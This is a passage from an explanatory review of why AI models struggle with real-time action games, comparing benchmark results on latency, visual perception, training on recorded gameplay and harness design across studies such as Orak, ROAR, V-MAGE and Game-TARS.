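| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 18.7% |

On the Mario game in the Orak benchmark, a small Llama model did as well as GPT-5. The Llama model has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and is small enough to run on a good laptop. GPT-5 was far ahead elsewhere in Orak. It completed 88.9% of the story milestones in *Pokémon Red*, while the Llama model completed none, and it scored 100% in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, compared with 20% for the Llama model. GPT-5's advantage in planning and puzzles did not help it get Mario over obstacles.

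The gaps between the leading models are also small compared with the variation between attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results had a standard deviation of 14.4 percentage points, so its average over 20 attempts is uncertain by about 3 points. Its 6.4-point lead over GPT-5 could be luck, but the gap between every model and the human novices is far too large to be explained that way.

It's less clear how much skill a score of about 30% requires, because Park and colleagues give no random baseline for Mario. The smallest Llama model covered 18.7% of the level, although in *Street Fighter III* it could not keep to the required answer format and did worse than a random player. Some of the distance seems to take almost no skill, since the character always runs to the right. If the random player in *lmgame-Bench* did cover 31% of the level, it got about as far as GPT-5 did in Orak. The two tests differ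 too much for a direct comparison, since the *lmgame-Bench* player had three lives and had to steer Mario itself, but a player that chose jump heights at random might score surprisingly well in Orak.

Some of the failures have little to do with timing. In the standard set-up for Mario, the model reviews its last action, makes a plan, and then picks a jump. Without the first two steps, GPT-4o's score fell from 34.1% to 29.6%, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama's fell from 31.8% to 21.2%. The review helped most when Mario was stuck in front of something tall, such as a pipe, because it could show that he had not moved and lead the model to choose a higher jump. A model that misses this can get a low score by spending the rest of its decisions jumping against the pipe.

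Orak also tests how much the pictures matter. The researchers gave five models that accept images either the coordinates, the screenshot, or both.

| Model | Coordinates only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 28.5% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | 34.1% | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 32.0% | 25.8% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.7% | 25.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 26.0% | 25.1% | 25.6% |

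(The paper's own version of this comparison lists 28.7% for Claude with coordinates. That is DeepSeek-R1's score in the main results, so it is probably a copying error, and the table here uses Claude's score from the main results.)

All five models did worse with only the image, which suggests that they have difficulty reading positions from the screen. Adding the image to the coordinates helped Gemini slightly and made the other four worse. The coordinates already describe everything Mario has to avoid, so the image added little information, and a model that misread it could have two conflicting descriptions of the scene.

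Giving the models exact object positions closed only a small part of their gap with human novices. Gemini gained the most, rising from 28.5% to 38.0%, but still trailed the novices by 62 points. In this test, neither slow answers nor trouble locating objects explains most of the gap.

Park and colleagues also report in the appendix that most models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, often misjudged the path of a jump when Mario was already in the air, so he hit an obstacle or an enemy killed him. One set of coordinates, like a single frame, doesn't show whether Mario is rising or falling, so the model has to compare it with the previous set.

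## The view that the models are too slow

Orak's Mario test paused the game during every call to the model, so its low scores don't show how much slow answers would hurt performance in a game that keeps running. The harm could be very large, because an enemy can travel several screen widths before even a perfectly chosen button press takes effect.

*The World Won't Wait* (2026), a study of agents in games that don't pause, calls this delay the "action age". Aggarwal and Welleck use the same idea in their definition, under which a task is real-time only if changes during the delay can make the chosen action worth less.

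Letting a model reason for longer is the usual way to get a better answer from it, but in a game that keeps running, the model then acts on an older picture of the game. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response in *The World Won't Wait*, about three times as long as in the test by Zhao and colleagues, who kept its reasoning short. *GPTNT* (2026) tests models on a game in which two players must talk each other through defusing a bomb, and every token a model writes uses up time on the bomb's clock.

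Comparing fast models with slow ones can't show how much slowness matters, because the models also differ in skill. A better test is to slow down a single model and see how its performance changes.

### Adding delay to the same model

In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this test in a shooting game they had built. For up to five minutes, the player walks around an arena, collecting coins and shooting at gun turrets or opponents. One level has a lone player. In the others, four players collect coins together, fight each other, or fight in two teams of two. Each level gives a score from 0 to 1. The models receive a screenshot and a text that lists, among other things, where the coins and turrets are.

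The game moves forward one step at a fixed interval of 250 or 40 milliseconds, whether or not the model has answered. Each answer controls one step. At any step without a new answer, the character does nothing.

For the delay experiment, Wang and colleagues ran an open model, Qwen 3.5 27B, on their own hardware at the 250-millisecond interval. They added a fixed delay to each of its answers and had it play every level with 20 random seeds, the starting values for the game's chance events. In levels with opponents, the model faced simple scripted bots whose speed stayed the same throughout.

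| Added delay | Median latency | Average score | Shots that hit | Steps with a new action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | – | 0.37 | 32% | 100% |
| None | 0.21 s | 0.33 | 27% | 74% |
| 0.25 s | 0.46 s | 0.29 | 25% | 49% |
| 1 s | 1.21 s | 0.18 | 14% | 20% |
| 3 s | 3.21 s | 0.12 | 7% | 8% |

Only the delay changed across the last four rows, so it caused the score to fall by almost two thirds. With three extra seconds of delay, turrets that had locked on to the model hit it 86% of the time, the same rate as for a player pressing random buttons. The model also defeated no opponents, so the points it still earned in the fighting levels came from staying alive.

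The experiment is less clear about why delay lowers the score so much. Longer delays made the model's answers less frequent as well as more out of date, and the character stood still between answers. At the longest delay, it did nothing in 92% of the steps. Some of the lost score must come from standing still in front of a turret rather than from acting on old pictures, and the score might have fallen less if the harness had kept the character moving between answers.

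How much real-time play lowers a model's score also depends on the game. Wang and colleagues adapted two existing tests, in which four agents build or cook together, to run in real time in the same way. When the game changed from waiting for the model to the 40-millisecond interval, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell only from 45% to 40% in the building test and stayed at 55% in the cooking test. In the shooting game's cooperative level, it fell from 70% to 5%. An opponent can move during a three-second delay, while a half-finished wall stays where it is. A timed jump past a moving enemy is more like the shooting game.

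### Speed against quality

If delay hurts performance this much, a worse model that answers sooner may beat a better one. Kang, Zhang and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025). They found, according to Lin, Sun and colleagues (2025) in *Accelerating Multi-modal LLM Gaming Performance via Input Prediction and Mishit Correction*, that cutting latency can greatly improve performance even when it makes the model somewhat less accurate. The method in *Win Fast or Lose Slow* chooses the model's size, and how precisely its numbers are stored, to fit the time available. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *S1Arena-MM* that this method did better in a trading simulation and a fighting game.

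A simple calculation shows when speed should win. Suppose that events which make an earlier choice useless happen at random, on average λ times a second. The chance that a choice is still good after *ℓ* seconds is then

e^(−λ*ℓ*).

If such an event comes every two seconds (λ = 0.5), an answer that takes 0.2 seconds is still good 90% of the time, and one that takes 3.2 seconds only 20% of the time. To make up for this, the slower model would have to choose well about four and a half times as often as the faster one. If such an event comes once a minute, the slower model would have to choose well only about 5% more often.

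The single-player level in *ROAR* shows the trade with real models, all with their reasoning mode switched off.

| Player | Median latency | Game waits | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9 s | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 s | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
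| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.1 s | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.07 s | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Scripted bot | under 0.001 s | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

When the game pauses for each move, Gemini scores more than two and a half times as much as Qwen 3.5 27B. At the 250-millisecond interval, Qwen is ahead by several times the uncertainty in the scores. At 40 milliseconds, the two are tied. The scripted bot beats every model in both real-time settings. These results are the best evidence that slowness can hide a model's ability, since Gemini plays the level almost perfectly when it has time.

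Wang and colleagues also tried several ways to improve a model's decisions, including giving Gemini more kinds of input. With a screenshot and text, Gemini averaged 0.86 over the single-player and cooperative levels when the game paused for its response. Adding a depth map and a list of nearby sounds raised the average to 0.90. In real time, at the 250-millisecond interval, the extra input raised latency from 3.0 to 3.8 seconds, and the score stayed at 0.18.

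This fits the latency argument but supports it only weakly, because the gain of 0.04 with the game waiting is within the margin of error. A larger change in the input gave more mixed results. Adding the screenshot to the text doubled Gemini's latency from 1.5 to 3.0 seconds. Its score still rose in real time, from 0.12 to 0.18, but that gain was about a tenth of the one with the game waiting, where the score rose from 0.27 to 0.86.

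Wang and colleagues gave Gemini a memory and several rounds of reasoning before each action. This improved its play when the game paused for each action, but raised its latency from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. In real time, the additions therefore helped only marginally at the 250-millisecond interval and made play worse at the 40-millisecond interval. The same additions raised the latency of the small Qwen 3.5 9B only from about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and it kept some of the benefit in real time.

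Some of a model's latency comes from the company's servers. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) therefore adds a second clock, on which every token uses the same amount of game time whichever model writes it. The gaps between the 12 models it tested persisted on this clock, so faster servers alone would not make them equal. More reasoning had mixed effects under time pressure, as the trade-off between reasoning and speed would predict. On the ordinary clock, the best model succeeded 44.0% of the time.

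### Models that answer in about a second

If latency is the main obstacle, a model that answers quickly should play nearly as well when the game doesn't pause for its answers. Lin, Chen and colleagues tested this with 33 open models on 33 browser games, each with five tasks. Twelve were fast decision models, which read the screen and give a probability for each legal action in a single pass, without writing any text. The other 21 were ordinary multimodal models. The researchers read their choice from the probabilities of the first answer token, so these models didn't reason either.

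In the real-time version, the game advanced by the model's median latency at every decision, which ranged from 0.09 to 1.14 seconds across models. Scores are the average share of each task that the model completed. The table shows the three slowest models and two whose scores changed a lot.

| Model | Latency | Game waits | Real time | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clef | 1.14 s | 30.9% | 28.1% | −2.8 | 4.0 |
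| OneJev-27B | 1.09 s | 39.8% | 38.2% | −1.6 | 3.4 |
| d3 | 0.78 s | 40.9% | 34.2% | −6.7 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B (Thinking) | 0.54 s | 20.5% | 26.6% | +6.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.17 s | 31.8% | 25.9% | −5.9 | 3.4 |

Across all 33 models, the changes ranged from −6.7 to +6.1 points, and about as many models gained as lost. The only change larger than two standard errors was a gain by Qwen3-Omni, and chance alone would produce one or two changes of that size among 33 models. The size of the change was only weakly related to latency. Qwen3.5-4B lost more than either of the two slowest models, although it answers about six times as fast.

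Extra playing time may explain why some scores rise when the game doesn't wait for the model. *GameWorld* (2026), which supplied the games, warns against comparing paused and real-time scores directly, because the same number of actions covers a longer stretch of play in real time. The extra time could offset some of the harm from late actions.

Despite this result, a one-second delay may still be harmful. With a standard error of 3.8 points, d3's true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of 14 points, a third of its score, to a gain of one. The average also includes games in which latency can't matter, such as *Minesweeper*, where the mines don't move while the player thinks. In the *ROAR* delay experiment, a latency of 1.2 seconds reduced Qwen 3.5 27B's score by almost half. A platform game with moving hazards could well be as sensitive to delay, and an average over 33 varied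 games would barely show it.

### A fast player with a slow adviser

Another remedy is to add a fast system that reacts while the model thinks. Zhao and colleagues list many versions of this idea. In some, the fast system is a second model, and in others it is a set of preprogrammed reflexes.

*The Latent Bridge* (Li and Shi, 2026) pairs two open models of similar size to play Atari games. The fast one, MiniCPM-o 4.5, chooses an action 15 times a second. The slow one, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, takes about 1.5 seconds to produce each piece of advice. The fast model keeps using the latest advice until more arrives.

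Li and Shi compared two ways of passing the slow model's advice to the fast model. One puts the slow model's text straight into the fast model's prompt. In the other, a small trained network, the latent bridge of the title, converts the slow model's internal numbers into eight extra inputs for the fast model. The table shows average game scores over 12 episodes of about half a minute each.

| Game | Fast model alone | With text advice | With the latent bridge |
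|---|---|---|---|
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 273 | 401 | 628 |
| *Road Runner* | 0 | 475 | 608 |
| *River Raid* | 994 | 639 | 566 |
| *Seaquest* | 57 | 143 | 125 |
| *Q\*bert* | 65 | 185 | 146 |
| *Enduro* | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| *Space Invaders* | 135 | 162 | 142 |

The latent bridge clearly beat text advice in *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Road Runner*, and the other five games were statistical ties. Compared with the fast model alone, advice helped in some games and did serious harm in *River Raid*. (Li and Shi also describe *Space Invaders* as a game in which the fast model does better alone, but these scores don't show it.)

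Both of the big gains need qualification. In *Road Runner*, the fast model scored zero alone because it defaulted to doing nothing, even with the coyote closing in. After Li and Shi retrained the part that picks its actions, it scored well without help and the advice made no difference. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, when they replaced the eight extra inputs with zeros or random numbers, the score fell from 666 to about 410, still well above the fast model's score alone. So roughly 40% of the improvement came from having extra inputs, whatever they contained.

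In *River Raid*, replacing the advice with zeros raised the score from 360 to 1,013. Li and Shi conclude that a slow adviser helps only in games where deliberation works better than fast reaction. They also found that advice brought no improvement in a driving simulator, even on routes with many turns.

They also produced some direct evidence on the effect of old information. Play got worse when they added earlier advice to the text prompt alongside the latest. The decline was gentle in *Ms. Pac-Man*, but in *Road Runner*, where obstacles arrive quickly, every episode scored zero once the prompt held three pieces of advice. The fast model couldn't tell which advice was newest, so confusion, rather than the age of the advice, may have caused part of the harm.

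Li and Shi trained the fast model to choose actions by imitating specialist agents, separately for each game, so none of this is zero-shot play. Even with this training, the model did badly in two games. In *Pong*, it matched the specialist's action only 25% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, and couldn't reliably move the paddle. In *Frostbite*, the game with the drifting ice, it did no better than guessing, and Li and Shi left the game out. The model could act every fifteenth of a second in both games, so it didn't fail because it was too slow.

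### Guessing what comes next

A player can also make up for delay by predicting the next observation and preparing an action for it. Lin, Sun and colleagues ran a useful test of this idea. Their paper has gaming in its title, but the experiment used a simulated humanoid learning to walk, controlled by a planning program rather than a language model.

The planner chooses three actions in advance and predicts the state after each one. As the humanoid carries them out, the program compares each new observation with the prediction. If the difference is small, a small network adjusts the next action. If it is large, the program discards the remaining actions and plans again.

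Over 500 steps, this cut the number of planning calls from 500 to 282 and the average time per step by 25%. The reward fell from 935 to 869. Without the correction, carrying out two planned actions at a time reduced the reward by 17%, and carrying out three reduced it by 85%.

These steps are very short, since the 25% saving was only nine milliseconds. A language model with a latency of six seconds would have to predict hundreds of frames, and in the walking task even three uncorrected steps were too many. The correction also requires something fast enough to check each new observation and change the action in time. Prediction may let a slow planner choose more of the actions where motion is regular, but the system still needs a fast player.

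### Fast models that still play badly

The main objection to the latency view is that the fast models play poorly even when the game waits for them. In the tests by Lin, Chen and colleagues, the best model completed 40.9% of the average task with the game paused, and the highest rate of fully completed tasks was 18.8%. Scores this low can't fall much when the game runs in real time, so a small drop is poor evidence that speed solves the problem. The two smallest models in *ROAR*, which answer in a tenth of a second or less, scored 0.12 and 0.06 in the single-player level with the game waiting.

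A defender of the latency view can reply that these models play badly because they skip reasoning to save time. Some evidence supports this. With reasoning switched on and the game paused, Qwen3.8-27B's progress in the browser games rose from 34.6% to 49.3%, and all 13 models that could reason improved. *The World Won't Wait* also found that GPT-6.1 Sol, which took 19 seconds a response, beat Jev, a faster decision model, in five of six types of game when the game waited.

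Qwen wrote an average of 1,636 tokens of reasoning per decision. It would have to write about 8,000 tokens a second to fit that into the 0.2 seconds per decision at which Qwen 3.5 27B played *ROAR*. Even at that speed, the result with the game paused suggests it would leave about half of the average task undone.

Reasoning also did little to help models predict whether objects will collide, a skill that timed jumps depend on. Lin, Chen and colleagues showed the models short videos and asked whether two objects would touch, or whether a car was about to crash. Guessing gives 50%, and no model got more than 61% right on either question. With reasoning switched on, none got more than 58%.

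Practice, by contrast, improved one model's scores but hardly changed its latency. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 4 E4B, the fastest model in their test, on the single-player level for 30,000 steps. Its score rose from 0.06 to 0.17 with the game waiting, and from zero to 0.14 at the 250-millisecond interval.

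## The view that the models lack visual and motor skill

The Gemma model that Wang and colleagues trained on their shooting game got better without getting faster, so it had lacked some skill that practice could supply. On this view, most failures in action games have the same cause. A foundation model has seen a vast number of pictures and read many descriptions of games, but it has rarely seen a button press together with what the character did next, so it would run into a pit even with unlimited time to decide. *SIMA 2* (2025), in which the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind presents an agent for 3D games, also traces the problem to training, in which language models never learned to act or to understand what their actions do.

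The missing skill could lie in seeing where things are, in predicting where they will be, or in turning the decision to jump into the right button press. A model that places the edge of the pit 20 pixels too far away jumps too late, however good its timing. A model that sees everything correctly but treats a walking enemy as stationary may land on it. A model that sees and predicts well can still press the button briefly when the gap needs a long press, because it has never learned how the length of a press affects the length of a jump.

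If a model's only weakness is poor vision, giving it the exact positions of objects should fix the problem. It should help much less if the model can't predict movement or press buttons at the right time. The models in Orak's Mario test had exact positions and still finished far behind human novices, so poor vision can't have been their only problem.

### Five action games with the clock stopped

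In *V-MAGE*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well models control action games when given unlimited time to decide. The five games have more than 30 levels in total. In *Flappy Bird*, the model flies a bird through gaps between pipes, and in *Pong* it moves both paddles to keep a ball in play. In the other three, it plays a version of *Super Mario Bros.*, steers a car to a trophy, and runs through a tunnel full of obstacles in *Tempest Run*.

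The games run at 30 frames a second and pause for a decision every third frame, or every tenth of a second of play. The model gets the current screenshot, the previous three, and what it wrote about those three, then picks one action from a short list. Five people who had not practised the games played with the same rules, screenshots and pauses.

GPT-5 did best, averaging 43.4% of the human score. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 36.3%, GPT-4o 26.6%, and a player choosing actions at random 11.0%.

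| Level | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Random | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*, easiest level | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 10 |
| *Flappy Bird*, easiest level, no gravity | 3.30 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 10 |
| *Flappy Bird*, normal rules | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 10 |
| Mario, jumping only | 92 | 249 | 69 | 900 |
| Mario, jumping with enemies | 694 | 690 | 329 | 1,300 |
| Mario, copy of the original opening level | 19 | 340 | 8 | 800 |

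The Mario scores count coins and defeated enemies at 100 points each, so they don't measure how far Mario got. But in a level that involves only jumping for coins, people collected about nine and GPT-4o about one. Slow answers can't explain this gap because the game paused for them, and neither can the pictures and controls, because people did well with them.

### Telling the models where things are

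Zheng and colleagues then added a text description of the game's state on one level of *Flappy Bird* and one of *Pong*. The *Flappy Bird* level has no gravity, so the bird stays at the same height until the model moves it.

| Player | *Flappy Bird*, pictures | With text | *Pong*, pictures | With text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42 | 4.89 | 0.32 | over 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 4.55 | 0.20 | 3.89 |
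| InternVL2.5 78B | 0.59 | 2.39 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.35 | 2.17 | 0.21 | 1.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Random | 0.52 | | 0.18 | |
| People | over 10 | | over 10 | |

With only pictures, every model played *Pong* about as badly as the random player. With the text, Gemini 2.0 Flash played as well as people did, so its only problem in this game was seeing. The other models improved less, and in *Flappy Bird* even the best scored less than half as much as people did.

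The text helped far more here than exact positions did in Orak, where they added less than ten points to Gemini 2.5 Pro's distance in Mario. This is probably because the model can correct a slightly wrong move of a paddle or a weightless bird a tenth of a second later. In Orak the model can't change the height of a jump after choosing it, so it needs to predict the whole arc in advance.

Zheng and colleagues also used some levels to test single abilities, by counting how often a model beat the random player's average score. GPT-4o did so in 98% of rounds when it had to steer a car to a trophy on an open field, which mostly requires seeing where the car and the trophy are. On the three *Pong* levels, which test tracking, it did so in 29% of rounds, and all seven models fell between 25% and 33%. Random play would give about the same result. The random player averaged 0.63, 0.39 and 0.06 points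 on the three levels, so it can have scored a point in at most 36% of its rounds.

V-MAGE's "timing" test is less informative. It uses the *Flappy Bird* levels without gravity, where the main task is to line the bird up with the next gap. A model can do this early and then hold its height, so the test is a weak measure of whether it can press a button at the right moment.

Giving Qwen2.5-VL 72B more screenshots or sharper ones hardly helped. Its average rose from 21.7% of the human score to 23.1% when it received eight past screenshots instead of three, and to 22.8% when the screenshots were sharper. The model may have made little use of the detail in them. In *Flappy Bird* it changed its written reasoning only once in about 19 responses, although the pipes kept moving, while GPT-4o changed its reasoning almost every time. Zheng and colleagues call Qwen's behavior anchoring bias, meaning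 that a model relies on its earlier description and misses small changes in the picture.

The researchers also checked 494 of GPT-4o's responses by hand. In Mario, they marked 47 with a general perception error, such as misjudging where something was, and ten with a general reasoning error. In only five responses, all in the car game, was the chosen action clearly wrong given the model's own description of the scene. GPT-4o's actions mostly fit its descriptions, but those descriptions were often wrong, so the knowing-doing gap that Zhang and colleagues described in *Link's Awakening* played little part here.

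### Newer models and still pictures

The models in V-MAGE date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones see better. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The largest group, 31%, came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, which a player also has to judge before a jump. Another 23% came from miscounting.

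Extra reasoning did little to improve answers to visual questions. Kelly and colleagues group questions into sets of four close variants and measure how often a model gets all four right on four tries each. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. If the same holds in games, a pause gives a model time to plan but does little to help it see where the enemy is.

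The 73% figure partly reflects how the test was built, though, because pictures accompany 58% of the questions and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. It is also a share of a small number of mistakes, since GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try. People who answered one question from each group got 90.8% right. The best models now read still pictures of this kind about as reliably as a person making a casual effort.

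Results from other 2026 tests differ on how much of the visual problem remains. *HumanVQA* (2026) is the most favourable to the models. Of 518 questions about images that nearly all its human participants got right, only two were missed by nine or more of eleven strong models. But in *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models tested before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra failed the same 16% of the 2,876 items, and visual tracking was among the weak areas. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) asked models to follow a path through an image step by step. Most lost it within the first one or two moves, and none followed a whole path correctly. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), 53% of failures were perception errors and 41% were failures to infer something the picture only implied.

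A single misreading can end a run in a platform game, so reading most pictures correctly isn't enough. GPT-6 Astra answered 96.8% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* on a single try, but it scored 73.9% when it had to get all four visual variants right every time.

The newest models also play unreliably even though they see well. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.1% on *Humanity's First Exam*. Zhao and colleagues tested it, at a lower reasoning setting, on browser games in which a player who does nothing soon gets hurt or loses. The game paused during each call to the model, and each call allowed one action. The model won only 56.7% of the time, even though it could start again after losing. Some of those losses may have little to do with skill, because the set-up allowed at most 100 actions per game. Failure to see where things are, the defect that V-MAGE exposed most clearly, has therefore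 become a weaker explanation for why the best current models lose. Poor prediction is harder to rule out, because a still picture can't test it. When Lin, Chen and colleagues showed open models short videos, the models were barely better than chance at saying whether two objects would collide.

### Learning from recorded play

If the models fail because they lack practice, training them on gameplay should fix the problem. Several groups have trained large models on recordings of human play that pair each frame with the buttons the player was pressing. Such recordings are scarce because ordinary gameplay videos don't include the button presses.

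In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) found a large supply of online videos in which players display a picture of their controller in a corner, with the pressed buttons lit up. The researchers, mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, trained a program to read the buttons from this picture, with an average accuracy of 96% per frame. They covered the picture so that their game-playing model couldn't copy the buttons from it. The resulting dataset contains 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games, including about 7,400 hours (18.4%) of platform games.

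The Chinese company ByteDance recorded players directly for two agents built on vision-language models. For *Game-TARS* (2025), players spoke their thoughts aloud as they played, so the model could learn when to think as well as what to press. *Lumine* (2025) describes an agent trained on the adventure game *Genshin Impact*, first with 1,731 hours of ordinary play, then with 200 hours of play matched with instructions, and finally with 15 hours that included written reasoning. SIMA 2 started from a small version of Google's Gemini and learned mainly from human play, mixed with Gemini's usual training data so it would keep its other abilities.

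| Agent | Gameplay data | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Game-TARS | over 20,000 hours, more than 500 games | keyboard and mouse actions at intervals of 50 to 100 milliseconds |
| Lumine | about 1,950 hours, one game | 30 keyboard and mouse actions a second, from five pictures a second |
| SIMA 2 | human play in ten 3D games and research environments | keyboard and mouse actions, several at a time |
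| NitroGen | 40,000 hours, more than 1,000 games | 16 gamepad actions from each picture |

All four learn mainly by imitation, which means predicting what the human player pressed next. A running player holds the same button for many steps, and in the Game-TARS recordings more than 90% of actions repeated the one before. A model can therefore predict most actions correctly by copying the last one, without ever learning when to jump.

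*Game-TARS* remedies this by halving an action's weight in training each time it is repeated. Without this change, a model predicted 59% of actions correctly, but only 12% where the action differed from the previous one. With it, overall accuracy, the usual measure, fell to 47%, but accuracy on changed actions rose to 39%. The second model had learned much more about when to press something new, and it succeeded in 22% of fighting tasks in *Minecraft*, up from 15%.

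Magne and colleagues had a related problem. Their model too often pressed no buttons, so they dropped every stretch of video in which the player was inactive for more than half the time. This could make the model worse at platform games, where standing still is the right action when waiting for a moving platform.

Small timing errors in the recordings matter too. The ByteDance researchers noticed that their equipment logged each press slightly later than the picture it belonged to. A model trained on such data could learn to react to the result of a press instead of deciding when to make it. The researchers corrected the delay by matching the recorded mouse movements to the cursor on the screen. NitroGen's videos contain similar small delays, which its researchers list as a source of noise in the data.

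Game-TARS also had to learn what the buttons do in an unfamiliar game. After its main training, it might press the space bar to jump even when the instructions gave the up arrow as the jump key. The researchers therefore swapped the keys at random in the training data and stated the new controls in the prompt, so that the model had to read them. In another exercise, they gave it images from before and after an action and had it name the action, which is close to teaching it directly what a button press does to a moving body.

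Reasoning was a poor substitute for this training. In a version of *Doom*, Game-TARS scored 13.2 when it acted without reasoning and 7.2 when it reasoned before every action. One cause was that, while reasoning, it wrongly concluded that it had already reached a goal. But in the number puzzle *2048*, reasoning raised its score from 445 to 986.

Lumine shows that a trained model can also be fast enough. It receives a new screen image every 0.2 seconds, or 12 frames at 60 frames a second, and can time a button press to within about two frames. The running jump described earlier had a 16-frame window, so Lumine's controls would be fast and precise enough for it. But its developers also cut its latency by a factor of 25, so its success in real time is evidence of speed as well as skill. Game-TARS's browser games and NitroGen's tests were paused while the model computed its next action, so their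 results are a better test of skill alone.

### Scores on unseen games

The best result on jumping in an unfamiliar game comes from *Game-TARS*. Its developers tried a small version of the model on four browser games that it had not trained on. In one, *Jump-Only*, the score is the number of levels completed in 20 seconds. The model beat the best score among at least four people who had never played the game. It also did better than the human players in a flying game.

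This is good evidence that practice on other games can carry over to timed jumps, but it is a small test. The model's score was its best of at least five runs, so it doesn't show how often the model failed. Twenty seconds is also too short to show whether it can make many jumps in a row, as a platform level requires.

Training on data from other games also helped Game-TARS in *Minecraft*, raising its success rate from 42% to 65%. Adding other kinds of data, such as questions about images and recordings of agents using a computer, raised it to 72%. Game-TARS had trained on *Minecraft* too, so these results show that skills transfer between games but not how well it would play a new one.

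The other three agents provide less evidence about platform games. Without further training, Lumine completed a 100-minute mission in *Wuthering Waves* and the roughly five-hour opening chapter of *Honkai: Star Rail*. It had never seen either game, but neither is a platform game. *SIMA 2* reports measured results on two games outside its agent's training, *Minecraft* and the Viking survival game *ASKA*. It reports only qualitative observations of the agent playing *The Gunk*, an adventure game with platforming, and the early part of that game mainly requires finding the way and using a suction tool.

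Three of NitroGen's ten test games are side-scrollers, and Magne and colleagues report that it can control 2D platform games precisely. But they measured transfer on two held-out games of other kinds, a dungeon game seen from above at an angle and a 3D role-playing game. They trained NitroGen further on each game and compared it with an identical model trained from scratch.

NitroGen's head start improved results by an average of 10% in the dungeon game and 25% in the role-playing game. These gains are relative, so 25% could mean going from 40% of tasks to 50%. With 30 hours of data from the role-playing game, the gain was 52% in combat and 25% in navigation, but only 5% in tasks specific to that game. Skill may also transfer poorly between platform games, because each has its own running speed, gravity and rules for holding the jump button, so what a player learns about jumping in one may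 be partly wrong in the next.

Park and colleagues trained two small Llama models on recorded play from games in Orak other than *Super Mario*, then tested them on *Super Mario*. After training, the share of the level covered rose from 18.7% to 26.7% for the model with 1 billion parameters and from 31.8% to 34.4% for the one with 3 billion. Both gains are within the spread of the scores, so they may be due to chance.

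Even a real gain would be weak evidence of better motor skill. The recordings came from language models such as GPT-4o, which covered only 34.1% of the Mario level, so the models trained on these recordings had no expert jumping to imitate. They also learned from text, not from the screen. The smallest model may just have become better at following the required answer format, which had given it trouble in *Street Fighter III*.

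### Practice and zero-shot play

A defender of zero-shot testing can object that training on gameplay changes what the test measures. The point of testing a general-purpose model on an old console game is to find out whether broad knowledge of pictures, physics and games is enough to play it. A model that succeeds after training on 20,000 hours of recorded play shows that practice works, which the specialist Atari agents had already shown. Game-TARS had not trained on *Jump-Only*, so its play there was still zero-shot in the narrow sense, but its training data included a great many characters running and jumping.

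People who are new to a game still bring relevant practice to it. The novices in these tests were new to the particular games, or had at least not trained on them, but most had probably played others. All of them had spent years running, catching things and judging when to cross a road. A vision-language model has no comparable experience. Comparing it with an adult who has never played *Pong* therefore shows the value of that experience more than how quickly either of them learns.

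The amount of practice still matters. Someone who played for two hours every day would need about 27 years to reach twenty thousand hours. People evidently need far less experience with games to pick up a new one, perhaps because they apply so much of what they have learned outside games.

The fair comparison depends on the purpose of the score. A test of whether a model's general knowledge is enough to control a moving body should use models without gameplay training, and failures on that test count against them. To find out whether a general-purpose system can learn to act quickly in unfamiliar places, it makes more sense to allow practice on other games and hold out the test game, as the ByteDance researchers did with *Jump-Only*. A whole platform game, held out in the same way and scored over many attempts, would be a much better test of whether these agents have learned to jump.

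## The view that the fault lies in how the model is connected to the game

A developer can change the harness, the software that connects the model to the game, instead of training the model on recorded play. Some researchers think the usual harness is the main problem, because it requires quick reactions from a model that is good at planning.

The argument is that most harnesses ask for only one action, or a short sequence, per call, so the model takes several seconds to work out that the character should jump and then produces one press lasting a tenth of a second. An engineer who had to keep a drone level in the wind would write a control program, try it, and fix it when the drone crashed, rather than send one command every six seconds. People don't think about every press in a platform game either. Current models are very good at writing programs, and a test that doesn't let them write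 any leaves out what they do best.

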